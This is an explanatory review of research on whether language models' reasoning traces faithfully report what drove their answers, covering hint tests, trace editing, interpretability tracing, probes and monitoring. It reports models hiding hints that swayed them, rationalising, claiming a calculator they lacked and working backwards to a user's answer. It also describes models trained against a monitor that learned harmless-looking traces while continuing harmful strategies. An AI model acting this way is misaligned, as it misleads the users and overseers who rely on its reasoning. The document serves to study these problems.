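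Reading the whole trace may still not tell people how it led to the answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) determined which steps in a model's text affected which later ones, then asked people to identify these connections. Individual readers were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Similarly, Lim's participants did not agree much on which step led most directly to the answer, even in texts of three or four steps. Agreement was no higher than 0.37 for any format, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

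People can find a false statement in a trace, such as "Miami is in California", without following the argument. Checking individual claims may be the most realistic use of a trace for ordinary users, but it would not tell them whether the model had relied on a false claim.

It is also unclear how many people read traces. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight of nine participants said they reviewed them sometimes or often, but the researchers had deliberately recruited experienced users. All the other studies showed people the text and paid or asked them to judge it. In ordinary use, people usually have to click a button to see a summary, and most participants in Kim's experiment never clicked on a source.

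None of these experiments tested the summaries that ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude display, or followed users over weeks to see whether they learn when to doubt the summaries. Participants also judged one finished answer at a time, whereas someone who supervises an AI agent has to watch reasoning that accumulates over hours, often with no single answer to accept or reject.

The errors in these experiments may also be easier for a reader to spot than those newer models make. Sun, Park and Lim planted theirs, and Palod used real mistakes by R1, which dates from January 2025. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes as obvious as moving Miami to California.

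## Tests of whether reasoning traces report what drove the answer

A reasoning trace may look flawless even if it never mentions something that led the model to its answer. Careful readers can catch false statements in a trace but not omissions like this. Researchers test for omissions by changing the question or the trace and checking whether the answer changes in a way the trace does not explain.

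### Adding a hint to the question

In the most common experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a different option. For example, Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model answers B without the hint and C with it, the researchers check whether its trace mentions the professor. A trace that justifies C on its merits without mentioning the professor counts as unfaithful, because the hint changed the answer.

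Researchers count only the questions on which the model switched to the hinted option, since there is no evidence that the hint mattered on the others. The score is the share of these answers whose traces mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they showed models a prompt in which the correct option always had the same letter, such as B. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the favoured letter but never mentioned the pattern in their explanations. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. When the pattern led to a wrong answer, the models still wrote detailed reasoning for it.

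Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the test on models trained to reason at length. They added six kinds of hint to exam questions, many of them at graduate level. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a trace's length is not evidence that it is complete.

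More recent models do better on average, but they vary a lot. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated Chen's test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, including several released between late 2025 and early 2026. The 41,832 answers work out to 498 questions per model, each asked once without a hint and once with each of the six hints. Hints changed 10,276 answers, or about 29% of the hinted ones. The table compares Young's highest and lowest results with earlier ones, including a 2025 test by Chua and Evans.

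| Tested by | Model | Traces that mention the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-V3 | 7% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% |

The two results for R1 differ by 20 points, so these percentages depend on the questions, the hints and the scoring as well as on the model. Scorers have to decide, for example, whether a passing reference to the professor counts as a mention. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. A five-point gap between two models therefore means little, because the choice of scoring method can change the result by more than that.

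The hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with people were among those it mentioned least often, at a rate of 53.9%. These hints are also the most realistic, because users often tell a chatbot what they already think.

A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young concludes that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it when they answer. The search doesn't establish this, since a trace can mention the hint without saying that it affected the answer, and answers may mention it less often because they are usually shorter than traces. The gap still matters to users, because someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about a hint that the trace mentions.

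### Cutting and editing the trace

Lanham and colleagues (2023) kept the question the same and changed the reasoning trace. They cut traces short, paraphrased them, replaced them with meaningless filler or inserted mistakes, and then had the model answer. If the answer stays the same without the reasoning, the model evidently did not need that reasoning. Barez and colleagues give an example from this work in which a trace for √144 includes the step 144 = 12 × 12, and the model still answered 12 when that step was removed. The effect of the edits varied considerably between tasks.

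Editing tests measure whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, not whether the reasoning accurately describes what produced the answer. Suppose a professor's hint leads a model to write a one-sided argument for C, and the argument then leads it to answer C. Deleting the argument would change the answer, so the trace passes the test even though it omits the hint. A trace can also fail the test and still be accurate. A person who can add 5 and 12 in her head gets 17 whether or not she writes the sum down, but the written sum may still correctly describe what she did.

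Removing or altering a step in a trace may produce text that the model would never have written, so the answer can change because the input is strange rather than because the model relied on that step. Barez and colleagues call separating these explanations an open problem. They also cite experiments in which strings of dots helped models solve problems they had previously failed, and others in which models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. Some of the benefit of a trace may therefore come from the extra computation the model does while writing it, regardless of its content.

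### Steps that look important

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid strange edits by letting the model continue its own text. They stop a trace after a given step and have the model finish it 50 times. They use the share of runs that reach the original answer to estimate how likely that answer was from there. They measure a step's importance, which they call its advantage, as the likelihood after the step minus the likelihood before it.

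One trace, for a geometry problem, contained two similar moments of self-doubt. In the first, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. This had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This led it to find a sign error in the placement of the point, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%. A reader could not tell from the wording which of the two sentences mattered.

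In the solutions of the smallest model that Du and colleagues studied, fewer than one step in 40 changed the likelihood by a clear margin. They then tested whether other language models could find these steps by reading the solutions. On mathematics problems like those used to train some of these readers, the best reader not trained for the task scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed.

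Training helped readers identify important steps, but mostly in failed solutions. Of the 0.5% of steps that trained readers rated most important, 55–60% were important in solutions that ended in a wrong answer, compared with 8–16% in solutions that ended in a right answer. Part of this difference may be an artifact of the method, because the decisive step in a failed solution is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to guess.

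The readers were models, and the traces came from small models working mostly on mathematics, so the experiment does not show how well people would do on a current chatbot's trace. But its result is consistent with the finding that people did barely better than guessing at identifying which steps in a trace had led to which others.

A step with a low advantage can still be true and useful. If a model would write 144 = 12 × 12 every time it reached that point, the step adds nothing to the likelihood of answering 12, even if the model needs it. The measure shows where the outcome was still undecided. In a hint test, Du and colleagues gave one small reasoning model 100 moral questions. Without a hint, 58% of its traces contained at least one step that changed the likely outcome. With a hint, only 15% did, and the model's answer agreed with the hint 95% of the time. The hint had mostly settled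 the answer before the model began reasoning, and this would be true even if the trace mentioned the hint.

### Opposite questions, same answer

Hints are artificial, and a model could be unfaithful about them but faithful otherwise. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful traces without adding hints or editing anything. They asked 15 models pairs of opposite questions, such as "Is the Ajay River south of the Salar de Arizaro?" and "Is the Salar de Arizaro south of the Ajay River?" The river is in India and the Salar, a salt flat, is in Argentina, so the right answers are no and yes.

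Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 99% of the time that the river is not south of the Salar, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When the names were swapped, it answered 63% of the time that the Salar is not south of the river, reasoning that "south" isn't meaningful for places on different continents. Each trace looks passable on its own, but neither mentions that the order of the names affects the answer.

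The researchers counted a model as unfaithful on a pair of questions only if it met two conditions. Its accuracy on the two questions, over ten answers to each, had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, as when it is right nine times on one and four times on the other. It also had to lean towards yes or no across the whole group of similar questions, in the direction that would produce its mistakes. Of 4,834 pairs, GPT-4o mini was unfaithful on 13.49%, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42% and DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a small budget for extended reasoning, was unfaithful on two pairs, or 0.04%.

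The same Claude model mentioned Chen's hints only a quarter of the time. The results are compatible because the hint test counts only answers that a hint is known to have changed, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues count all pairs, including the great majority in which no hidden bias showed up. Suppose a bias decides one answer in 100 and the trace never mentions it. Chen's method would find that traces mention the bias 0% of the time, while Arcuschin's would find about 1% of cases unfaithful. Arcuschin's figure is a better guide to how often a trace will mislead a user asking ordinary factual questions, while Chen's is better for a user who wants to know whether a trace would reveal a bias that is present.

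The low rates could be too high or too low. Ambiguous questions inflate them, since a model can reasonably answer no twice if "larger" could mean two things. Rates ran from 3.2% to 19.6% in earlier versions of the study, before the researchers improved their filter for ambiguity. They estimate that around 2% of the remaining data is ambiguous, which is well above the rates for R1 and Claude. The rates also leave out any hidden bias that shifts accuracy by less than 50 points or happens to favour the right answer.

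A model with no bias towards yes or no might also contradict itself because different wording leads it to recall different facts. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, models changed only the facts, such as by giving two release dates for one film. In about 18% they kept the facts and changed the argument, as Gemini did with the river, and differences in recall can't explain those. When the researchers let Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason for much longer, it was slightly less faithful, because it made up reasons to answer questions it had previously declined for lack of information.

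Arcuschin and colleagues also found faulty reasoning behind correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. One problem asks for which whole numbers *n* the equation 2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ* has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, showed that *n* = 1 works, tried one example for *n* = 2 that failed, and declared that "after careful examination" there were no solutions for any larger *n*. The answer is right, but the trace contains no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step obviously invalid. A reader who knows some mathematics could spot this gap, but would still not learn how the model reached the correct answer.

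### Four conditions, a triangle and a thousand papers

Barez and colleagues use these experiments to argue that a trace on its own does not explain an answer. They set four conditions for a faithful trace and illustrate some of them with a model finding the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. In its trace, the model squares both sides, adds the squares to get 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. The table shows how a trace for this problem could break each condition.

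| Condition | What it requires | How the trace could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Changing a step would affect the answer | Researchers reverse a step and the model still answers 30 |
| Causal dependence | The answer comes from the reasoning | The question includes a false hint that the sides add up to 32, and the model answers 32 whatever its earlier steps found |
| Completeness | The trace includes every factor that was critical to the answer | The model remembers the answer from its training data and writes out a calculation |
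| Soundness | The steps follow proper rules of reasoning | The trace gives the long side as 16 and later uses 13 without noting a correction |

The last case is what Barez and colleagues call a silent correction. Following the trace literally gives 5 + 12 + 16 = 33, but the model answers 30, so it must have found 13 in some way that the trace does not show.

Soundness does not fit well with the other conditions. Barez and colleagues say that it is not a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason badly, but they then describe all four conditions as jointly necessary. If a model reaches a wrong diagnosis through a bad argument, a faithful trace has to contain that argument. People want a model's reasoning to be sound, and soundness helps them use the trace, but only the other three conditions bear on whether the trace reports the reasoning correctly.

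The earlier objection that people's own reasons are often incomplete also applies to traces. Barez and colleagues answer that in critical matters people can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, but users often fail to check traces this way. Developers can also train a model, deliberately or by accident, in ways that stop its trace from reflecting its computation. Lastly, inspecting a model's internal states is legitimate, whereas freely inspecting a person's thoughts is not.

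To find out how many researchers rely on reasoning traces, Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers about chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025. They used GPT-4o to identify which claims in each paper would fail if traces did not reflect the model's computation. It judged that 21.7% of the papers had a method or safety argument that would fail. An example of such an argument is that a medical system is explainable because it prints its reasoning. Another 15.2% presented traces to readers as explanations, but none of their claims depended on the traces being accurate.

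The 21.7% is probably too high. A person who labelled 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts rejected ten that it had placed in this group. A random 100 should contain about 22 such papers, so the person may have rejected nearly half of them, which would put the true share closer to 12%. Most of the disagreements were over papers that used traces within a method, for example as a training signal, but made no explicit claim about interpretability. Barez and colleagues also checked three high-stakes fields and found the practice in 14 of 35 medical papers, 14 of 37 on autonomous robots and 3 of 13 on law and finance. The medical and robotics shares are worrying even though the groups are small. The count doesn't cover papers written since mid-2025, after the warnings about traces had become better known.

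### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test is too strict. A network does many things at once, and a readable account has to leave most of them out, so a missing hint may only mean that the account is incomplete. They repeated the test on three small models and again found that when the answer switched, the trace usually left out the hint. This happened at least 80% of the time for every combination of model, question set and hint. They then applied other tests to the same traces. Replacing the whole trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. They also made the models forget a single reasoning step to see whether the answer changed. For one model, at least half of the traces they could assess this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

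Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each hinted question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* traces would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the chance at *k* = 16 was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. When the hint was hidden in metadata or took the form of black squares marking an option, more attempts hardly raised it. They read the rise for the professor's opinion as a sign that those traces had been incomplete, since more attempts would not raise the chance for a model that never reports the hint.

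The 90% is much less encouraging for someone who reads only one trace. If each trace mentions the professor with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶, which is about 90% when *p* is only 13%. In reality *p* would differ from question to question, but a chatbot user sees one trace and has no way to know whether it is one of those that leave the professor out.

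Zaman and Srivastava show that a hint can alter the reasoning a model writes, and that the altered reasoning then helps to change the answer, even if it never mentions the hint. The trace therefore helps produce the answer, but rationalisation could work the same way. A student might hear that her professor favours answer C, start to find arguments for C more convincing, write them down and be persuaded by them.

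Much of the disagreement is about which omissions matter. Barez and colleagues allow a faithful trace to leave out almost everything the network does, as long as it includes the critical factors. In the hint test, the omitted factor is always one that changed the answer, so I would call these traces unfaithful about the hint, even where they are accurate about the rest. Zaman and Srivastava, who do not claim that all traces are faithful, are right that the test does not measure the rest, and that a developer could get a perfect score by training a model to mention hints without making its traces any more accurate.

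### Predicting what the model will do

Researchers can also judge an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict the model's answers in similar cases. If a model's explanation gives the patient's age as the main reason for a heart disease diagnosis, an observer should expect a different answer for a similar but younger patient. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Most of their questions asked for a yes-or-no judgement about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave.

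A model answered a question and explained its answer. Another model, the predictor, then guessed how the first would answer a related question that differed in at most two facts. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. If *b* is the share of correct guesses without explanations and *w* the share with them, the measure is

(*w* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

which Mayne and colleagues call the normalised simulatability gain. It gives the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered. If a predictor improves from 70% to 80%, for example, it has made up 10 of the 30 points it was missing, a gain of 33%. A gain of 100% would mean that the explanations made every guess correct, and a negative gain that they made the guesses worse.

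Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 points in raw accuracy. The main experiment used explanations that the models wrote for users, and a check with reasoning traces led to the same conclusions. Even a perfect explanation would not produce a gain of 100%, because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. But Qwen3-32B's gain of 35.6% was well below the 77.8% that Mayne and colleagues estimated was the most it could achieve.

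An explanation may help a predictor just by giving a sensible reason for the answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Averaged by family, the gain was 30.2–35.9% with a model's own explanations and 28.0–33.2% with the borrowed ones. Mayne and colleagues emphasize the difference of 1.7 to 4.3 points as evidence that models have some access to their own workings. It is good evidence, especially since the borrowed explanations often came from stronger models. But roughly nine tenths of the gain did not depend on such access. A borrowed explanation can be right about how another model decides only because the two models decide in similar ways.

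The explanations were also sometimes badly wrong. Depending on the model, 5–15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the stated principle cannot have decided both cases.

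These results contradict the claim that a model's account of itself is worthless, but they are less useful for deciding how far a person should trust a particular explanation. The predictors were language models, the questions came mostly from tables of facts, and the average gain covers a wide range, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diagnosing diabetes. More capable models also do not clearly explain themselves better. The gain rose with size among the smaller models whose weights are public, but showed no clear trend among the commercial ones. Young likewise found that a model's family and training method predicted its score on the hint test better than its size did.

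### Traces as warnings

A trace can be useful even when it does not faithfully explain the answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justifies it with textbook medicine. The justification misrepresents where the diagnosis came from, but a doctor can check it against the patient. They warn that the justification could also make the doctor trust the model too much and hide an error visible only in how the model really reached its answer.

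A trace can also be a warning. If an agent's trace contains a plan to delete the records of its actions, a supervisor has reason to stop the agent, whatever else the trace leaves out. Traces can serve as warnings even if only some of the bad cases show up in the text, but to certify answers as sound they would have to show nearly all of them, because the reader would be relying on the absence of anything suspicious. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that traces are better for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones.

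Suppose 10 of every 100 answers rest on an improper hint, and the reasoning trace mentions the hint in a quarter of those cases and never otherwise. If a trace mentions the hint, the reader knows the answer rests on it. If it doesn't, the reader's estimate that the answer rests on the hint should fall only from 10% to 7.7%, because 7.5 of the 97.5 answers without a mention still do. If traces mentioned the hint in 90% of the cases where it was used, like those of the best model in Young's test, the estimate would fall to about 1.1%.

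Supervisors of AI agents have a better chance of detecting a plan than users who read a single trace. If a plan runs through ten separate traces and each has a 25% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is about 94%. This assumes the chances are independent, which they may not be, since whatever keeps the plan out of one trace may well keep it out of the next.

The evidence on whether traces reveal bad behaviour is mixed. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it reported harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If that held generally, traces would be most complete where a warning matters most. But Chen and colleagues found that when training led models to exploit hints for a higher score, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which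 Baker and colleagues rewarded models in training for traces that a monitor classified as harmless. The models learned to write harmless-looking traces while continuing the harmful strategy. Developers who try to improve traces in this way can therefore make them useless as warnings.

Defenders of monitoring reply that hint tests look at the easiest thing to leave out, because a model can copy an answer from a hint without writing anything about it. If a model can't carry out a complicated plan without writing down intermediate steps, those steps have to appear in the trace. OpenAI has said that monitoring its agents' traces would probably have caught the Hugging Face break-in had the monitor been running, according to Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They also report that OpenAI found its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, substantially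 harder to monitor this way than earlier models, and able to complete many more tasks with no trace at all. As models do more without writing, there is less reason to expect their plans to appear in their traces.

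## Comparing reasoning traces with a model's internal states

Hint tests and editing tests compare a trace with a model's answers. They can show that a trace leaves something out, but they reveal little about what the network did instead. To find that out, researchers have to look at its internal states.

### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, added 36 and 59 by two paths but explained its answer by carrying the 1. One path estimated the sum's rough size, where a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. The other found the last digit, where a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that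 ends in 5.

The last-digit feature is also active in text that contains no sums, such as when the model was about to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Each volume's year is 1959 plus its number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

Claude gave its one-word answer, 95, before the researchers asked how it had got there. They also traced the 95 in this longer conversation and found the same two paths. The example is weak evidence about reasoning traces because the explanation came after the answer. If Claude had written out the carrying first, it could have used those steps to reach the answer.

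### Working backwards from a hint

Lindsey and colleagues also traced answers that the model gave after writing out its reasoning. One problem required the square root of 0.64, which the network found by taking the square root of 64, as it had written. Another required the cosine of 23423, which the model could not compute directly. In one attempt it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the researchers saw no sign of any calculation in the network.

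In another attempt, the user told the model that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5. The network divided the user's 4 by 5 and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. In the trace, it then multiplied 0.8 by 5 to get 4. A user reading the trace would see a calculation that confirmed their answer.

The researchers then changed the number the user suggested, and the trace ended at the new number each time. In the square root problem, the model reached the right answer whatever the user suggested. This comparison needs no access to the network, so an ordinary hint test could have exposed the problem. Tracing the network's internal steps also revealed the backwards division. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from writing 0.8, which is good evidence that the division happened.

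Tracing can also support a model's explanation of its answer. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under her ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude chose disturbed vision and explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active before Claude answered, although the question did not contain the word. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude's most likely suggestion became loss of appetite, a symptom of gallbladder problems, which it had also represented.

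### How certain the tracing is

A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so researchers can't learn much by reading neurons one at a time. To address this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in a companion paper, trained a replacement network to reproduce the original's computation using features in place of neurons. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

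For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly each feature influenced the others and the answer. They discard the weak links, group similar features by hand and draw a diagram of what remains. Since the diagram describes the replacement model, they treat it as a hypothesis about Claude and test it by suppressing or swapping the features in Claude itself.

Rudin's objection to imitations applies here because the replacement model does not match the original perfectly. The tests on Claude partly answer this objection, but some are less independent than they appear because the researchers' method of intervening guarantees certain effects inside the network. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in what the model writes, such as 1995 becoming 1998.

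The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, it captured only a small part of what the network did. It also doesn't explain why a network attends to one part of a prompt and not another, so it can't show why Claude used the 4 in the user's message. Finding a mechanism this way is therefore stronger evidence than failing to find one. The researchers saw no calculation behind the claim about a calculator, but they note that the method could have missed one.

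### Settled before the writing ends

Probes take fewer resources than tracing, and researchers can run them along a whole reasoning trace. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) at Harvard University and the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to find out when a model's final answer becomes predictable. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up test of general academic knowledge, and the harder ones from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

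At each point in a trace, the researchers predicted the model's final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the internal states, cut the trace short and made the model answer at once, and had a second language model read the text so far and report which answer, if any, the first model had settled on. If the probe is right long before the second model is, the internal states indicated the answer before the text disclosed it.

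On the easier questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the reader reached similar accuracy only later. One question asked what people had meant by "New World Order". The probe predicted R1's final answer with over 90% confidence before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change.

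The mismatch score compares how fast each method's accuracy rose along the trace. A score near 0 means the text and the internal states moved towards the answer together.

| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easier | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, harder | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, easier | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, harder | 0.227 | 0.185 |

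For R1, the mismatch almost disappears on the harder questions, and Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning there genuine. For GPT-OSS, it falls by only about half, so the rule that hard questions produce faithful traces holds much better for R1 than for GPT-OSS.

The researchers call the text that R1 writes after its answer is predictable "performative". That may be too strong, since a student who is 90% sure of an answer can sensibly go through the other options, and a model that does the same is checking its answer. But on most easy questions the checking made little difference. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy and generated 68% less text. A trace can accurately show the order in which a model considered the options and still mislead a reader about how undecided the model was.

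Expressions of doubt were somewhat better evidence. In 215 of 522 traces on the easier questions, the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a sudden insight in 2.0% of the steps in those traces and 4.5% of the steps in the rest. The paper's abstract says such moments occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts, but these figures show only about a twofold difference. When R1 writes that it should reconsider, its internal states may already strongly favor one answer.

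Among versions of R1, the final answer was predictable earlier in the largest model than in the smaller ones, which had to write more before they reached it. If that holds generally, more answers will be predictable early as models improve, and readers will learn less from their traces. That would fit OpenAI's September 2026 report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's.

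### A whiteboard for someone with no memory

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, think people misread reasoning traces by mistaking them for another kind of text. In their thought experiment, you are solving a problem in a room with a whiteboard, and your memory is wiped every ten seconds. In each interval you can read the board and add one word, until you write down the solution.

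If you were solving a problem on a board, you would use it to store what you need next. You might do several steps in your head and write only the result, or use abbreviations that a visitor would misread or not understand. The board would be essential to your solution, but the visitor could still get your reasoning wrong.

A language model produces each word using only the text so far. In practice, programs store the model's earlier internal states to save time, but the model could recompute all of them from that text. On this view, the reasoning trace is working memory, so it has to contain whatever the next steps need but does not have to record how the model produced the text.

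Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, to show that a computation can depend on a written record that doesn't make its rule clear. To get the next number, you multiply the first number by the last, the second by the second last, and so on, then add the products, so 42 is 14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14. A program that writes each number down and uses the list to compute the next one depends completely on the list, but nobody could be sure of the rule from seeing 1, 1, 2, 5, 14.

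The program could also work out two numbers at a time and write only the second, leaving 1, 5, 42. Or it could add 10 to each number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads, leaving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. Both programs would be just as accurate, but someone who read the second list literally would get every number wrong.

The argument shows that a useful trace need not be complete or mean what it seems to mean, but not how often real traces are like this. A model learns from text written by people, so its words probably keep much of their ordinary meaning when it reads them back. A working memory can also be helpful to read. For example, the numbers 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 are correct intermediate results that anyone who knows the rule can check.

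The whiteboard analogy fits the results from R1. A model that can answer in one step doesn't need to write anything down, so its trace may have little to do with its answer. When a question takes more computation than one step allows, the model has to store results in the text, which gives a reader a better chance of following the computation. Even then, the trace would usually fail Barez and colleagues' completeness condition if a critical step happened inside the model between one word and the next.

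### Translating internal states into sentences

Levy and colleagues want researchers to decode traces as stored states instead of reading them as English. Anthropic has tried a more direct approach, translating the internal states themselves. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy learns to turn an internal state, a long list of numbers, into a few short paragraphs. The other learns to turn the paragraphs back into the numbers. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, because a description that makes this possible must contain much of the information in the state.

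The researchers measure how much of the variation between states the rebuilt numbers capture. Always guessing the average state would score 0, and a perfect copy would score 1. Their tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This training doesn't reward descriptions for being true or readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained the copies on summaries by another Claude model, which they had asked what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a passage. The descriptions therefore started as one model's guesses about another, and this training then pushed them towards whatever helped rebuild the numbers.

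Some of the descriptions have held up when the researchers checked them in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or other languages, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

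In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and relied on that result. The tracing method of Lindsey and colleagues led to the same conclusion. A user would reasonably have believed that the number came from the tool.

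The researchers could also edit a description and turn it back into numbers. When Opus was writing a couplet, its internal state at the end of the first line already contained a plan to end the second line with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then steered the model with the difference between the original and edited numbers. The second line then ended with "a ferocious mouse". This worked only about half the time, and some of the results were garbled.

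### Invented details

The descriptions also include details that are not in the text. When Opus read a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Descriptions of the couplet quoted lines that are not in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false claims were common and that their rate stayed about the same throughout training.

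Claims in the descriptions about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and a claim that appeared at several neighbouring words was more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually made the reconstructed numbers less accurate than deleting a false one did, but the effect was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. The researchers advise reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

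All of this concerns claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check against that text. Claims that the model was planning a rhyme or had noticed an error can't be checked this way. Since the tool invented chronicles, it probably sometimes invents thoughts too. The researchers acknowledge that it could add inferences that aren't in the model's internal state. The subtitle of Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", a stronger claim than the paper makes.

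Like a reasoning trace, a fluent description of a model's internal states can be plausible without being faithful. Researchers can check the description against traced features or training data. If a company showed such descriptions to its users, the users could not check them, and might trust them more than a reasoning trace because they seem to come from inside the model. The computation required makes this unlikely for now, since the tool writes about 500 tokens for each state it describes. Its developers say it becomes impractical on texts of more than about 10,000 tokens.

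### Reading single words

*A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a simpler tool that leaves less room for invention. For every word in the model's vocabulary, the lens identifies the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. The researchers average this effect over 1,000 passages so that the pattern reflects a general readiness to produce the word, not its use in one sentence. When applied to an internal state, the lens gives a ranked list of words.

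Anthropic asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens listed "spider", although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. When they told Claude to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven". *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, so the method does not require access to Claude.

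People still have to interpret the words the lens shows, even though the lens cannot produce a made-up account. When Claude failed to keep a forbidden subject out of its internal states, the lens often showed "damn" and "failure". Anthropic writes that this looks as though Claude had recognised its lapse. The lens shows that the model had become more likely to say "damn", but not why.

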